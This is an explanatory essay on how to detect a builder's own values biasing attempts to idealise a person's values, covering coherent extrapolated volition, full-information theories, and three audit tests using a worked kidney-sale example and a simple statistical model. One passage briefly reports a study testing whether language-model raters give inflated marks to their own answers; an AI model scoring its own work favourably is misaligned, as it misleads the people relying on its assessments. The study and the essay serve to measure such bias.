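# Detecting Builder Bias in Value Idealisation Without a Known Correct Answer

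## Value idealisation and why its builder's bias is hard to measure

Value idealisation is the attempt to work out what a person would value if they were better informed, more reflective or more consistent. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what is good for a person, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed using it to choose the goals of a very powerful machine. Any method of idealisation is designed by someone with values of their own.

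Suppose Ruth thinks the law should forbid people to sell a kidney. On a scale from 0 (forbid all sales) to 10 (allow them freely), she stands at 3. She is interviewed by two teams, one whose members all already favour kidney sales and one whose members all already oppose them, and she gives both the same answers. Each team then tries to find where she would stand if she understood the matter better. The first team works through transplant waiting lists and the deaths on them, treats her recoil from the trade as squeamishness, and concludes that an informed Ruth would accept a regulated market, at 8 on the scale. The second team works through the histories of people who sold a kidney to clear a debt and regretted it, treats the same recoil as a settled conviction about what money should not buy, and places her at 2.

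Neither team relied on a false statement, and each can defend every step it took. Yet the two teams reached opposite verdicts for the same woman, and each team's verdict matches its own view.

Ruth is the *subject*, the person whose values are being idealised. Each team is a *builder*, the person or team that decides the *idealisation procedure*. This procedure is the method for working out, from a subject's present values, what she would value under stated better conditions. Ruth's *starting values* are her position at the interview. The *revision* is the change from these to her idealised values, which is +5 for the first team and −1 for the second. An auditor wants to know how much of each revision comes from Ruth. The part that comes from the builder's own values is *builder bias*.

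### From ideal observers to coherent extrapolated volition

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth argued that to call an act right is to say how any ideal observer would react to it under suitable conditions. His theory uses the same observer for everyone. Richard Brandt took a similar approach in his early work, but he and Peter Railton later became the standard examples of full-information theorists, who start from a particular person instead. On Railton's version, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person who made no mistakes in reasoning would want the actual person to want. Ruth's two teams are attempting something of this kind, since they want the answer that is right for Ruth.

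Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, place his proposal in the same family as Brandt's and Railton's. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI far more capable than its makers should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they were improved in four ways, so far as their improved wishes agree.

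The least problematic improvement is to imagine that we *knew more*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he had known this, he would have asked for box B, so giving him box A does not help him. The next least problematic is to imagine that we *thought faster*, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. With another week of thought, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way and prefer it.

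The third clause concerns what we would want if we *were more the people we wished we were*. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. If the procedure reduces his hatred, Fred gives up the plan and is horrified that he ever had it, so on this account his volition does not include the killing. Finally, the procedure should consider what we would want if we *had grown up farther together*. A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide, so the procedure must also extrapolate how people influence one another, though it may leave out some influences, such as trashy television.

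The rest of the formula limits the output to matters on which many people's extrapolated wishes converge and support each other. It also has the machine take into account how people want their wishes to be extrapolated and interpreted.

The clauses rely increasingly on the builder's judgement. Anyone can settle the diamond case by opening the boxes. In the case of Steve, the builder has to side with one part of Fred against another, though Fred makes this easy by condemning his own hatred. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, leaves open which parts of a self should control which others. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour the general approach, ask which extrapolation algorithm to use and why, and they single out the clause about growing up together as especially vulnerable.

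### What the starting definition leaves in the builder's hands

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers' morality out of the result. He wrote that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he insisted again in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the good builders of such a machine do not directly impress their personal values on it. But somebody has to define the idealised sense of "want" before a machine can find out what people want in that sense. He called the extrapolation procedure a "dynamic" and pointed out that the name guarantees nothing, since it could also be given to a process that replaces a person with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

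His remedy was to use the first dynamic to search for a better one. The programmers write a definition of volition that is good enough to start with, and the machine uses it to work out which definition people would prefer, which then replaces the first. He acknowledged that the programmers still choose the starting point. He left open whether different acceptable starting definitions would settle at different end points, each the best by its own criterion, or all converge on much the same one.

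The two possibilities have very different implications for an audit. If every acceptable definition leads to the same result, the builder's initial bias disappears, and Ruth's two teams would eventually agree. If different definitions lead to different results, the bias survives and now has the backing of a procedure the builder started. Nobody has run such a process on humanity or anyone else, so we have only arguments about which possibility is true.

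Yudkowsky also remarked that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the outcome. Accidents like this don't push the outcome towards any particular view on kidney sales, whereas a builder's values push it towards the builder's own view.

He did quantify one part of the builder's influence. He used the word "gerrymandering" for searching through acceptable procedures to find the one that suits you especially well. He would allow a project about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen tries would be 4 bits. The measure is useful, but it counts only the choice among finished candidates. A team that produced a single procedure would score zero, even if it had built its own convictions into that procedure from the start.

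Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, grants that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. It also addresses the objection that people want different things and that whoever builds the machine will decide how to combine them. It replies that a builder can still look for the option that is least like being a jerk. This is good advice about motives, but both of Ruth's teams may have followed it sincerely.

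### The circle

Sincerity would matter less if an auditor could measure the tilt directly. The difficulty comes from the way in which people ordinarily measure bias.

1. Bias is the distance between a result and the truth. If a shop's scale shows 1.2 kg for a certified 1 kg weight, it reads 0.2 kg too high.
2. In Ruth's case the result is the position that a builder reports, such as the first team's 8. The truth is the position that a correct idealisation of Ruth would return.
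3. Nobody can observe that position. The Ruth who has heard everything and thought it all through does not exist, so the auditor must work out her view from the Ruth who does.
4. To work it out, the auditor must apply some idealisation procedure.
5. That procedure has a builder as well, who also has views on kidney sales.

An auditor who follows these steps compares one builder's output with another's and assumes the second is correct. The auditor could use a third procedure to check that assumption, but the third procedure would need checking too.

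If the correct answer is 8, the first team has no bias and the second is 6 points too low. If it is 2, the second team is right and the first is 6 points too high. If it is 5, both are wrong by 3. The interview record and the two reports are not enough to determine which case is true. But the teams differ by 6 points in every case, so an audit can start from that gap.

One possible solution would be to ask Ruth. Yudkowsky defines the *distance* of an extrapolation as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, she could not make sense of the result at all. He advises people acting on behalf of others to stay at short distance, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of running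 each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

A builder who respects that limit gives an auditor something to check, which is a real but insufficient safeguard. The procedure is meant to correct Ruth's present view, so her present refusal cannot by itself prove the correction wrong. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He supposes that most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Ruth's agreement also proves little if the team chose what to explain to her and in what order.

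An auditor who judges procedures by a neutral standard such as wisdom faces a smaller version of the same circularity. You cannot define wisdom by asking which definition you would choose if you were wiser, because the question already uses the word. Yudkowsky proposes working in stages: ask which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, use that definition to describe a wiser self, and then ask that self for the next definition. This is no longer circular, and the answers may stabilise, but the first stage still depends on the builder's account of what knowing more and thinking faster involve.

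Easy cases offer a more practical check. According to Arbital, an algorithm deserves suspicion if it finds no coherent sense in which people would want to avoid being destroyed by a machine whose only goal is paperclips. An auditor should run tests like that because they catch gross failures with little effort. But both of Ruth's teams would pass, because a builder has no reason to bias answers that everyone agrees on beforehand.

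The same source compares agreement on CEV to that of two honest scientists who dispute the mass of the electron but agree to settle it by experiment. The comparison explains why people who differ on moral questions might accept a common procedure before they know its output. It does not extend to auditing that procedure for builder bias. The electron has the same mass whoever builds the apparatus, and a laboratory with no stake in the dispute can measure it again, but an auditor has no such independent way to check Ruth's idealised view.

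### When there may be no single correct answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the correct answer may not be fixed, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it is fixed but unknown.

If a robot's goal were written in a known place in its program, its designers could give it more knowledge, check that the goal had not changed, and so tell whether they had idealised the robot or altered it. People have no such separately stored goal. Ruth has feelings, principles and habits of thought, some of which conflict, and the procedure is supposed to turn them into something orderly. Her idealised values are whatever the procedure produces, so the builder cannot hold them constant while improving everything else.

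Full information does not remove the problem. If facts alone never determine what a person should want for its own sake, then knowing all the facts will not settle how Ruth should weigh a saved patient against a seller's regret. The order in which she learns the facts may also matter. She could reach a different view if she first spent a year among dialysis patients than if she first spent it among sellers, even if she eventually learned everything either way.

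Ruth also cannot easily settle the matter by choosing the procedure herself. Her present preferences about procedures may conflict too, or may favour one that shuts out inconvenient facts. If the idealised Ruth chooses instead, she will approve almost any procedure, including successful brainwashing, because people usually approve of a process that has changed them.

Carlsmith does not conclude that anything goes. The many possible idealised versions of a person may still agree on a good deal, and hardly any version of Ruth would want surgeons to take kidneys by force. Suppose that every defensible idealisation puts her somewhere between 4 and 7. Then the first team's 8 is at least 1 point too high and the second team's 2 at least 2 points too low. Between 4 and 7, however, the distance to the truth has no definite value, because there is no one point to measure from. (In practice the auditor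 does not know the range either, and would need procedures to find it.)

Builder bias persists inside that range. If a builder who favours kidney sales reports 7 and one who opposes them reports 4, neither has made an error, but the builders' opinions have determined what counts as Ruth's considered view. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their ideals by choosing which of their possible selves to listen to. When a builder runs the procedure for Ruth, they make those choices in her place. An audit can therefore look for the builder's influence on the result even where the result can't be called right or wrong.

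### Three tests that need no correct answer

A *symmetry check* compares how one procedure treats subjects the builder agrees with and matched subjects whose views the builder rejects. In a *builder swap*, different builders idealise the same subjects, as Ruth's two teams did, and the auditor compares the results. A *correlation audit* tests whether the prior views of many builders predict the idealisations they produce. Ruth's teams both reached verdicts that matched their prior views, but with only two teams, randomly assigning one verdict to each would produce the same match half the time.

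## Defining bias as dependence on the builder's views

The 6-point gap between Ruth's two teams is an example of *builder dependence*, which is how far the result moves when the builder's views change and the subject stays the same. Builder dependence can stand in for builder bias because an auditor can measure it using only results they can collect.

Testing laboratories work with a similar distinction, set out in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (1994) restricts its methods for estimating bias to cases where someone can establish an accepted reference value, for instance by preparing a sample of known content. An auditor of idealisations has no such reference value. But ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) also defines a laboratory *component* of bias, which is one laboratory's bias minus the bias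 of the method that all the laboratories use. The subtraction cancels the reference value and leaves the laboratory's position relative to the overall average.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with a shooting target seen from behind. A viewer who cannot see the bull's-eye cannot tell whether a tight cluster of shots is on target, but can still measure how widely the shots scatter. In one of their examples, a study of US asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. The study does not show which judge was closer to the right rate. It also does not show that opinions about asylum caused the gap, since the judges may also have differed in how carefully they read the files. Builder dependence is narrower than scatter because it counts only the differences between results that depend on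 the builders' views.

### A model of one result

It helps to recentre Ruth's scale by subtracting 5, so that 0 is the midpoint between forbidding all kidney sales and allowing them freely. Ruth, who stood at 3, now stands at −2. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study of idealisation. It treats each result as a sum:

y(s,b) = t(s) + c + βv(b) + noise

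- y(s,b) is the idealised position that builder b reports for subject s.
- t(s) is the position that an unbiased procedure would return for that subject. Nobody observes it.
- c is *shared bias*, a shift common to all the builders under comparison. If they all learned about kidney sales from one slanted textbook, the effect of the slant belongs here.
- v(b) is the builder's own position, on the same scale as the subject's.
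- β (beta) is builder dependence, the number of points by which the result rises when the builder's position rises by one point. At β = 0 the builder's views make no difference. A negative β would mean that builders lean against their own views so hard that they overcorrect.
- Noise is whatever would vary if the same builder did the same job again. It can be large: when software developers estimated the hours for one task on two separate days, their answers differed by 71% on average, according to Kahneman and colleagues.

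Noise aside, a result misses t(s) by c + βv(b).

Now add a second subject, Daniel, who stands at +2 and would allow most sales. Suppose that better information would moderate both people by 0.8, so that an unbiased procedure returns +1.2 for Daniel and −1.2 for Ruth. Let β be 0.6, and for the moment let there be no shared bias and no noise. Two builders, one at +1 and one at −1, then return these results:

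| | Daniel (starts at +2) | Ruth (starts at −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased procedure | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Builder at +1 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Builder at −1 | +0.6 | −1.8 |

The auditor has the starting positions and the four numbers in the last two rows. The first row is hidden.

### What a builder swap recovers

Because the subject stays the same in a builder swap, two builders at v₁ and v₂ return:

y(s,b₁) = t(s) + c + βv₁ + noise

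y(s,b₂) = t(s) + c + βv₂ + noise

Both lines contain t(s) and c, so subtracting one from the other removes them:

y(s,b₁) − y(s,b₂) = β(v₁ − v₂) + noise

The auditor can calculate β without the hidden row by dividing the gap by the distance between the builders. For Daniel, the gap is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the builders are 2 points apart, so β = 0.6. For Ruth, the gap is −0.6 − (−1.8) = 1.2, which again gives 0.6.

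Calculating β requires the builders' numerical positions. Ruth's original teams produced a gap of 6, but we know only that one team favoured kidney sales and the other opposed them. If they stood at +4 and −4, β would be 0.75, and if they stood at +3 and −3, it would be 1.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses the same cancellation to test whether language models give generous marks to answers that they wrote themselves. For each answer, it compares the model's score with the mean score from models of other families. Both scores are for the same text, so the quality of the answer and the difficulty of the question cannot explain a difference between them. Averaging the scores of several outside models also reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. The comparison would not reveal whether all the outside models were too lenient.

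Real data contain noise. If the noise in each result is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the estimate of β from one subject has a standard error of σ√2 / |v₁ − v₂|. With σ = 0.5 and builders 2 points apart, that is about 0.35, so an estimate of 0.6 would lie less than two standard errors from zero. Averaging over nine subjects, or using builders 6 points apart with a single subject, would cut the error to about 0.12. To estimate σ, the auditor can have each builder idealise the same subject more than once. Laboratories do the equivalent under what ISO calls repeatability conditions, where the same operator repeats the same test on identical items within a short time.

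Repetition does not help if the builders differ in something other than their views. Suppose the builder at +1 is also an economist, and that economic training by itself raises the result by 0.4. The gap becomes 1.6, so the auditor estimates β as 0.8, which is a third too high. An auditor should therefore choose builders who are alike in most respects except their views on the issue.

### What a symmetry check recovers

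The two subjects in a symmetry check, here Daniel and Ruth, start from different places, so the auditor works with their revisions. Call d(s) the *deserved correction*, the change that an unbiased procedure would make to the subject's starting position. The revision is then d(s) + c + βv(b) + noise, and the average for the two subjects is:

average revision = [d(Daniel) + d(Ruth)] / 2 + c + βv(b) + noise

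If the deserved corrections are equal and opposite, the first term is zero and the average is c + βv(b), plus noise. In the example, the deserved corrections are −0.8 for Daniel and +0.8 for Ruth. The builder at +1 moves Daniel by −0.2 and Ruth by +1.4, which averages to 0.6. The builder at −1 moves Daniel by −1.4 and Ruth by +0.2, which averages to −0.6. Each builder corrects the opponent seven times as much as the ally. Because there is no shared bias here and each builder is one point from the middle, the size of the average equals β, so both tests give 0.6.

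It may look odd that the model's builder at +1 puts Daniel at +1.8, which is further out than the builder's own view. Perhaps builders pull people towards themselves instead of pushing everyone in one direction. Suppose each builder moves the result 60% of the way from the unbiased answer to the builder's own position. The builder at +1 would then return +1.08 for Daniel and +0.12 for Ruth, and the builder at −1 would return −0.12 and −1.08. The swap still gives 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 for each subject, and the symmetry checks still give 0.6 and −0.6. So in this example the auditor does not need to know which of these two effects a builder's views have.

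A symmetry check needs only one builder, so an auditor can run it on a single finished procedure. It can also detect shared bias, which a swap cancels out. But the auditor has to assume something about t(s), which nobody observes.

### What a correlation audit recovers

With many builders, an auditor can plot the results for one subject against the builders' positions. The model predicts a straight line with slope β. For Ruth, builders at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would get results of −2.4, −1.8, −1.2, −0.6 and 0, a rise of 0.6 per point. At v = 0, the line has the value t(s) + c, which equals Ruth's unbiased position of −1.2 only because c is zero in this example. A straight line would not capture a pattern in which builders at both extremes push results the same way.

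Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, report data from which we can estimate a real slope of this kind. They asked 803 people in the United States to read about someone who had changed and to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much the change was due to that person's true self emerging. A builder who applies Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were has to make a similar judgement. Four of the changes went in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious, and four in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian.

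For the conservative changes, the mean rating fell from 7.03 among extremely conservative participants to 4.34 among extremely liberal ones, or about 0.45 points for each of the six steps between those groups. For the liberal changes, it rose from 5.54 to 6.22 across the same groups, or about 0.11 points per step. All participants read the same descriptions, so differences between the people described cannot explain either slope.

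The two slopes differ by a factor of four, so β should not be treated as a fixed trait of a group of builders. One likely reason for the difference is that the liberal changes included giving up greed and no longer vandalising abortion clinics, which many conservatives would also welcome. If so, general political orientation is a poor measure of v(b), and an auditor should record the builders' views on the specific issue. These participants rated invented people and did not build a procedure, so we cannot infer from the figures how large β would be in a full idealisation.

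The slope equals β only if builders' views are not correlated with other differences between them, such as their training or the subjects they choose to work on.

### What shared bias does to the three tests

Now suppose that c = 0.5, which raises every result in the example by half a point. The builder at +1 returns +2.3 for Daniel and −0.1 for Ruth, and the builder at −1 returns +1.1 and −1.3. The swap still gives (2.3 − 1.1) / 2 = 0.6, so it doesn't detect the shift. A correlation audit doesn't detect it either, because the whole line moves up by 0.5 and keeps its slope.

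The symmetry checks do change. The builder at +1 now has an average revision of 1.1, and the builder at −1 has −0.1. The second builder looks almost unbiased because a personal lean of −0.6 nearly cancels the shared +0.5. The second builder's results are therefore close to the truth, but they depend on the builder's views as much as the first builder's results do. If someone corrected the slanted textbook, the second builder's average revision would be the full −0.6.

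Election polls show how large a shared error can be, because the vote later reveals the true value. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 4,221 polls for 608 state-level elections in the United States between 1998 and 2014. Polls for the same election shared an error that averaged about 2 percentage points in size. The paper suggests that pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Comparing the polls with each other before election day could not have exposed this shared error. Across all the elections, the errors centred on roughly zero, because the polls overstated Republican support in some races and understated it in others. An auditor who averages over many issues could likewise find no overall tilt even though each issue has one.

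In the same study, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues gave polling firms no separate term in their model, so systematic differences between firms counted as variance. Similarly, an auditor who sees −0.6 and −1.8 for Ruth but has not recorded the builders' views has only unexplained scatter. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post that works through the polling model, concludes that adding a factor such as the firm reduces the variance but not the error common to the whole election. Adding v(b) likewise turns some of the scatter into measured builder dependence but leaves c unchanged.

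In a comment under that post, researchers report that they extended the polling model to 6,375 polls for US Senate elections from 1990 to 2022 and found a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors. If builders also became more alike, for example by using the same tools, their results would agree more closely, and a swap would reveal less of the remaining error.

Whether a bias is shared also depends on which builders are compared. A bias that follows the builders' views becomes shared when they all hold the same view. For example, two builders who both stand at +1 will both put Ruth at −0.6 even when c is zero. Swapping them shows no gap, although both results are 0.6 too high.

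### A false alarm

Suppose that nobody is biased, so β and c are both zero. Ruth's opposition rested largely on a false belief about how many donors die in surgery, and Daniel's support rested on a smaller mistake. An unbiased procedure moves Ruth up by 2.0, to 0, and Daniel down by 0.8, to +1.2. The average revision is (2.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. The biased builder at +1 produced the same average earlier, so an auditor who assumed equal and opposite corrections would accuse an unbiased builder of bias.

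A biased builder can also pass the test. If Daniel deserved a correction of −2.0 and Ruth one of +0.8, the unbiased average would be −0.6. The builder at +1 would add 0.6 and so pass with a score of zero.

A swap partly resolves the false alarm. Honest builders at +1 and −1 would return the same two results, so the gap is zero and the auditor can rule out builder dependence, but a bias shared by every builder remains possible. Suppose that both subjects deserved to move by 1.4 towards the middle and that every builder added 0.6 to both results. Ruth would again end at 0 and Daniel at +1.2. Because the results are the same in both cases, the auditor needs other evidence about how much each subject deserved to move, such as a list of each one's factual mistakes. A symmetry check therefore depends heavily on the choice of matched subjects.

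### What results alone cannot settle

The difficulty in the last example is general. Adding any number to t(s) for every subject and subtracting the same number from c leaves every result unchanged, so the results cannot separate t(s) from c, however many builders or subjects there are.

A pair of symmetry checks recovers β and c in the example with shared bias, but only because the deserved corrections there are equal and opposite. The checks gave 1.1 and −0.1. Half the difference is 0.6, which is β, and half the sum is 0.5, which is c. In the false alarm, both checks give 0.6, so the same calculation gives a shared bias of 0.6 when there is none.

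When no theoretical, certified or consensus value is available, ISO allows laboratories to use the mean of a specified population of measurements as the reference value. An auditor should not do the same for idealisation, because that would treat the average of the builders' results as the truth and make their shared bias zero by definition. With c = 0.5, for example, the average of the two builders' results for Ruth is −0.7, half a point above her unbiased position.

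Builder dependence also doesn't show which builder is wrong. Suppose the builder at +1 came to favour kidney sales by learning facts that would have moved Ruth too, and that this builder's result for her is exactly right. In the model, this means c = −0.6. The result from the builder at −1 is then 1.2 points too low, which accounts for the whole gap, but the swap still gives β = 0.6. A positive β means that the answer depends on who builds the procedure, so if there is a correct answer, at least one of the two builders must be wrong. If β is zero, the builders may still share an error.

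### When no correct answer exists

The model can do without t(s) where it has no definite value. Replace t(s) + c with a single term a(s), the result that a builder at 0 would report for that subject:

y(s,b) = a(s) + βv(b) + noise

The term a(s) does not have to be correct. It cancels in the swap, as t(s) and c did, so the gap is still β(v₁ − v₂). For Ruth, a β of 0.6 means that 1.2 points of what is presented as her considered view depend on which of the two builders did the work. A correlation audit can also still be interpreted the same way, since the slope does not involve a(s).

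The symmetry check does worse, because a deserved correction is a distance to t(s). Suppose, as before, that every defensible idealisation of Ruth lies between 4 and 7 on the original scale, which is −1 to +2 on the new one. Her deserved correction could then be anything from +1 to +4, so it makes no sense to ask whether it equals Daniel's. An auditor could still require builders to treat mirror-image subjects in mirror-image ways, as a fairness rule that everyone accepts beforehand. A builder who failed the check would have broken that rule, but the size of the failure would not measure an error.

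The table gives the conditions for each test under the original model, with noise left out.

| Test | Quantity recovered | Assumption needed | Bias missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder swap | β(v₁ − v₂), and β itself if the auditor knows the builders' positions | The builders differ only in their views | Shared bias, including any lean that both builders have |
| Symmetry check | c + βv(b) for one builder | The two subjects' deserved corrections are equal and opposite | A builder's lean that shared bias cancels, or any bias that unequal deserved corrections hide |
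| Correlation audit | β, as the slope of results on builders' views | Builders' views are unrelated to other differences that affect the results | Shared bias, and any effect of builders' views that does not follow a straight line |

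## The choices through which a builder's values enter

A builder dependence of 0.6 shows that Ruth's result moves with the builder's views, but not which step causes the movement. To find out, the auditor has to follow the procedure from the first interview to the final report and record the builder's decisions. Almost any idealisation leaves at least eight decisions to the builder, and most of them have more than one defensible answer. The examples below use invented numbers on Ruth's original scale from 0 to 10, where she starts at 3.

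### Whose values, and which of them

The builder first decides *who counts as a subject*. This is easy when a clinic asks about Ruth alone, and harder when a health ministry asks what "the people affected" would want. Suppose 60 patients are waiting for a kidney and 40 poor people might sell one. The patients' idealised positions average 8, and the potential sellers' average 3. The answer is 8 if the builder includes only the patients, for whom the ministry is responsible, and 6 if the builder includes everyone whose body is at stake.

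Yudkowsky faces this problem with infants. If you extrapolate the mind of a six-month-old by itself, you may find nothing in it that aims at becoming an adult human, because the expectation that it will become one comes from genes and parents. He would start with the humans alive today and let their combined volition decide whether to admit chimpanzees. This postpones the decision about chimpanzees but still gives them no part in it.

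The next decision is *which attitudes count as starting values*. David Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that theories of what is good for a person often count only some of her informed desires, partly to allow that she can knowingly sacrifice her own good. Philosophers have found it difficult to say which desires should count. Most of Ruth's opposition is concern for sellers she will never meet. A builder who wants to know what would be good for Ruth can leave that concern out. Her interest in getting a kidney if her own fail then remains, which puts her at 8. If the builder wants to know how she would vote, the concern must stay in, and she stays near 3. Some selection is normal. David Enoch observes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of them. The auditor should ask what rule the builder used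 to select them.

### What the subject learns, and how

Loeb (1995) quotes the two best-known standards for *information*. Railton wants the person to be "fully and vividly informed". Brandt asks which desires would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt's standard is less demanding than it sounds because, according to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the relevant facts are only those that the science of the person's day accepts or that publicly accessible evidence supports.

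Suppose researchers have followed paid donors for ten years and found little harm, but nobody has followed them for thirty. Under Brandt's standard, Ruth considers the ten-year findings and moves to 6. Under Railton's, she would also know how the donors fare after thirty years, which the builder has to estimate. A builder who expects many late kidney failures gives Ruth a grim estimate, and she stops at 4.

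Brandt also restricts the facts to those that are likely to have a specific effect on the person's desires. This sensibly excludes facts that are irrelevant to Ruth, such as the boiling point of tin. But to apply the restriction, the builder must predict which facts will affect her desires, and that prediction helps determine which facts she hears.

In Velleman's summary, the person must represent each relevant fact to herself repeatedly and vividly, but the builder still has to choose the medium. A builder could present deaths on the waiting list as a column of figures and sellers' regrets as filmed interviews, or do the reverse. Ruth would learn the same facts either way, but she might end at 3 after watching the sellers and at 7 after watching the patients. Filming both groups helps, but the builder must still decide whether to give them equal time or time in proportion to their numbers.

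Sobel's example of an ice-cream test suggests how to handle the order of the material. To find out which flavour someone likes best, you would keep them equally hungry for each sample, have them cleanse their palate in between, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first. An auditor can likewise ask a builder to repeat the procedure with the material in a different order.

Whole lives are harder to compare than flavours. Sobel recalls that he, Velleman, Connie Rosati and Loeb all doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to them. Sobel's own example was that someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

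Ruth would face this difficulty in comparing selling a kidney with waiting for one. If she imagines living both lives and remembers everything, the first will have changed her before she enters the second. If the builder erases her memory in between, she enters each life fresh but needs notes to compare them, and the builder decides what goes into the notes. She might reach 6 with her memories and 4 with the notes. Sobel accepts that full-information theories would be damaged if there were no workable way to provide such a forecast, though he still finds informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. The builder should record which lives the subject considered, in what order, and what she retained of each. An auditor should not accept "fully informed" as a substitute for these details.

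The builder must also choose *which arguments the subject hears*. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. The subject remains an altruist if the builder leaves the novel out as brainwashing, but becomes an egoist who is glad to have read it if the builder includes it as a real insight. The builder could exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its content, but that rule would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content. The rule might also exclude love of one's home town, since most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. A builder can also bias the result by admitting sound arguments from only one side.

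### Which traits improve

Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together accounts for people's influence on one another, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces "contributing to niceness". Accuracy alone could justify modelling social influence, but not emphasising niceness, because company can also make people prouder, more partisan or stricter with wrongdoers.

Suppose Daniel, who would allow most kidney sales, thinks a broker who cheats a seller deserves twenty years in prison. If the builder models every influence on Daniel over a long life, the modelled Daniel still thinks so. If the builder keeps only the influences that make people nicer, the modelled Daniel comes to favour five years. The builder can defend the full model as more accurate, and the selective one on the grounds that most people hope to become kinder. But someone who believes wrongdoers deserve severe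 punishment would say the selective model had damaged Daniel's judgement. A preference for niceness is easy to overlook in a procedure because few people object to it.

Yudkowsky could reply that he is tracking an ideal people already have. He distinguishes what is human from what is *humane*, by which he means what we, being human, wish we were. This reply works only if the subject has that wish, and Daniel may not want to be more lenient.

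Brandt's procedure has drawn a similar complaint. He offers it as a way to tell rational desires from irrational ones, but the book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that it instead separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. If so, the procedure promotes mental health, though Brandt presents it as correction by facts and logic.

### Conflicts, stopping and wording

The builder needs a rule for *settling conflicts*, both between subjects and within one. Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote and says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. This leaves open how to weigh the strength of a preference against the number of people who hold it. A builder who counts only heads would side with the 60%, while one who multiplies the number of people by the strength of their preference would side with the 10% if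 their preference was more than six times as strong.

Two of Ruth's own beliefs conflict. She believes that adults may decide what happens to their bodies, which by itself would put her at 8, and that nobody should have to sell an organ to clear a debt, which by itself would put her at 2. Suppose that after learning more she gives 60% of the weight to the first belief and 40% to the second. If the builder uses only the belief with more weight, she ends at 8. If the builder takes a weighted average, she ends at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6.

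*When reflection stops* can matter just as much. Ruth might stand at 6 after a month of study and at 4 after a year. A builder could stop at a month because longer forecasts are less reliable, or continue because Ruth's view is still changing. Carlsmith points out that any limit seems arbitrary. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is unclear why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

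A stopping rule can also hide a prediction about the answer. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely want to avoid a mistake and are advising a builder like him. He expects they would recommend extrapolating to a medium distance, past people's muddled first objections, because they believe everyone would have accepted Islam by then, though they could give this advice without mentioning Islam.

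Finally, the builder decides *how the result is put into words*. Yudkowsky at one point proposed that a remote, uncertain extrapolation should have much less force when it recommends an action than when it warns against one. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, we needn't fill our lives with it, but we should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. (He later moved such rules out of the starting design.)

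Under a rule like this, the builder's phrasing can determine what happens. Suppose the idealised Ruth leans uncertainly towards a small trial of paid donation. The builder could report this same leaning as a recommendation to start a trial, which may be too weak to act on, or as a warning that she would object to a ban on trials, which may be strong enough to prevent one.

### Justifying a choice without appeal to the answer

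Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what could justify any idealising condition. Sobel summarises the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. You have reason to check a watch's battery before you trust it, because there is a true time that the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Enoch argues that many theories of value give idealised desires this role by holding that such desires make things good for a person, so there is no independent truth for better-informed desires to track.

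These theorists could still say that they idealise because actual desires give implausible answers. Enoch considers a condition ad hoc if its only purpose is to repair those answers. He concedes that a theory has a better defence if it openly sets out to revise our ordinary thinking about value.

Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to track, which is what each option would really be like. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she could not have. Accurate information makes her desire respond to the real marriage, so we can justify informing her without assuming which choice is right for her. Similarly, the designers of the ice-cream test can choose their precautions under double-blind conditions, in which nobody knows which flavour anyone hopes will win.

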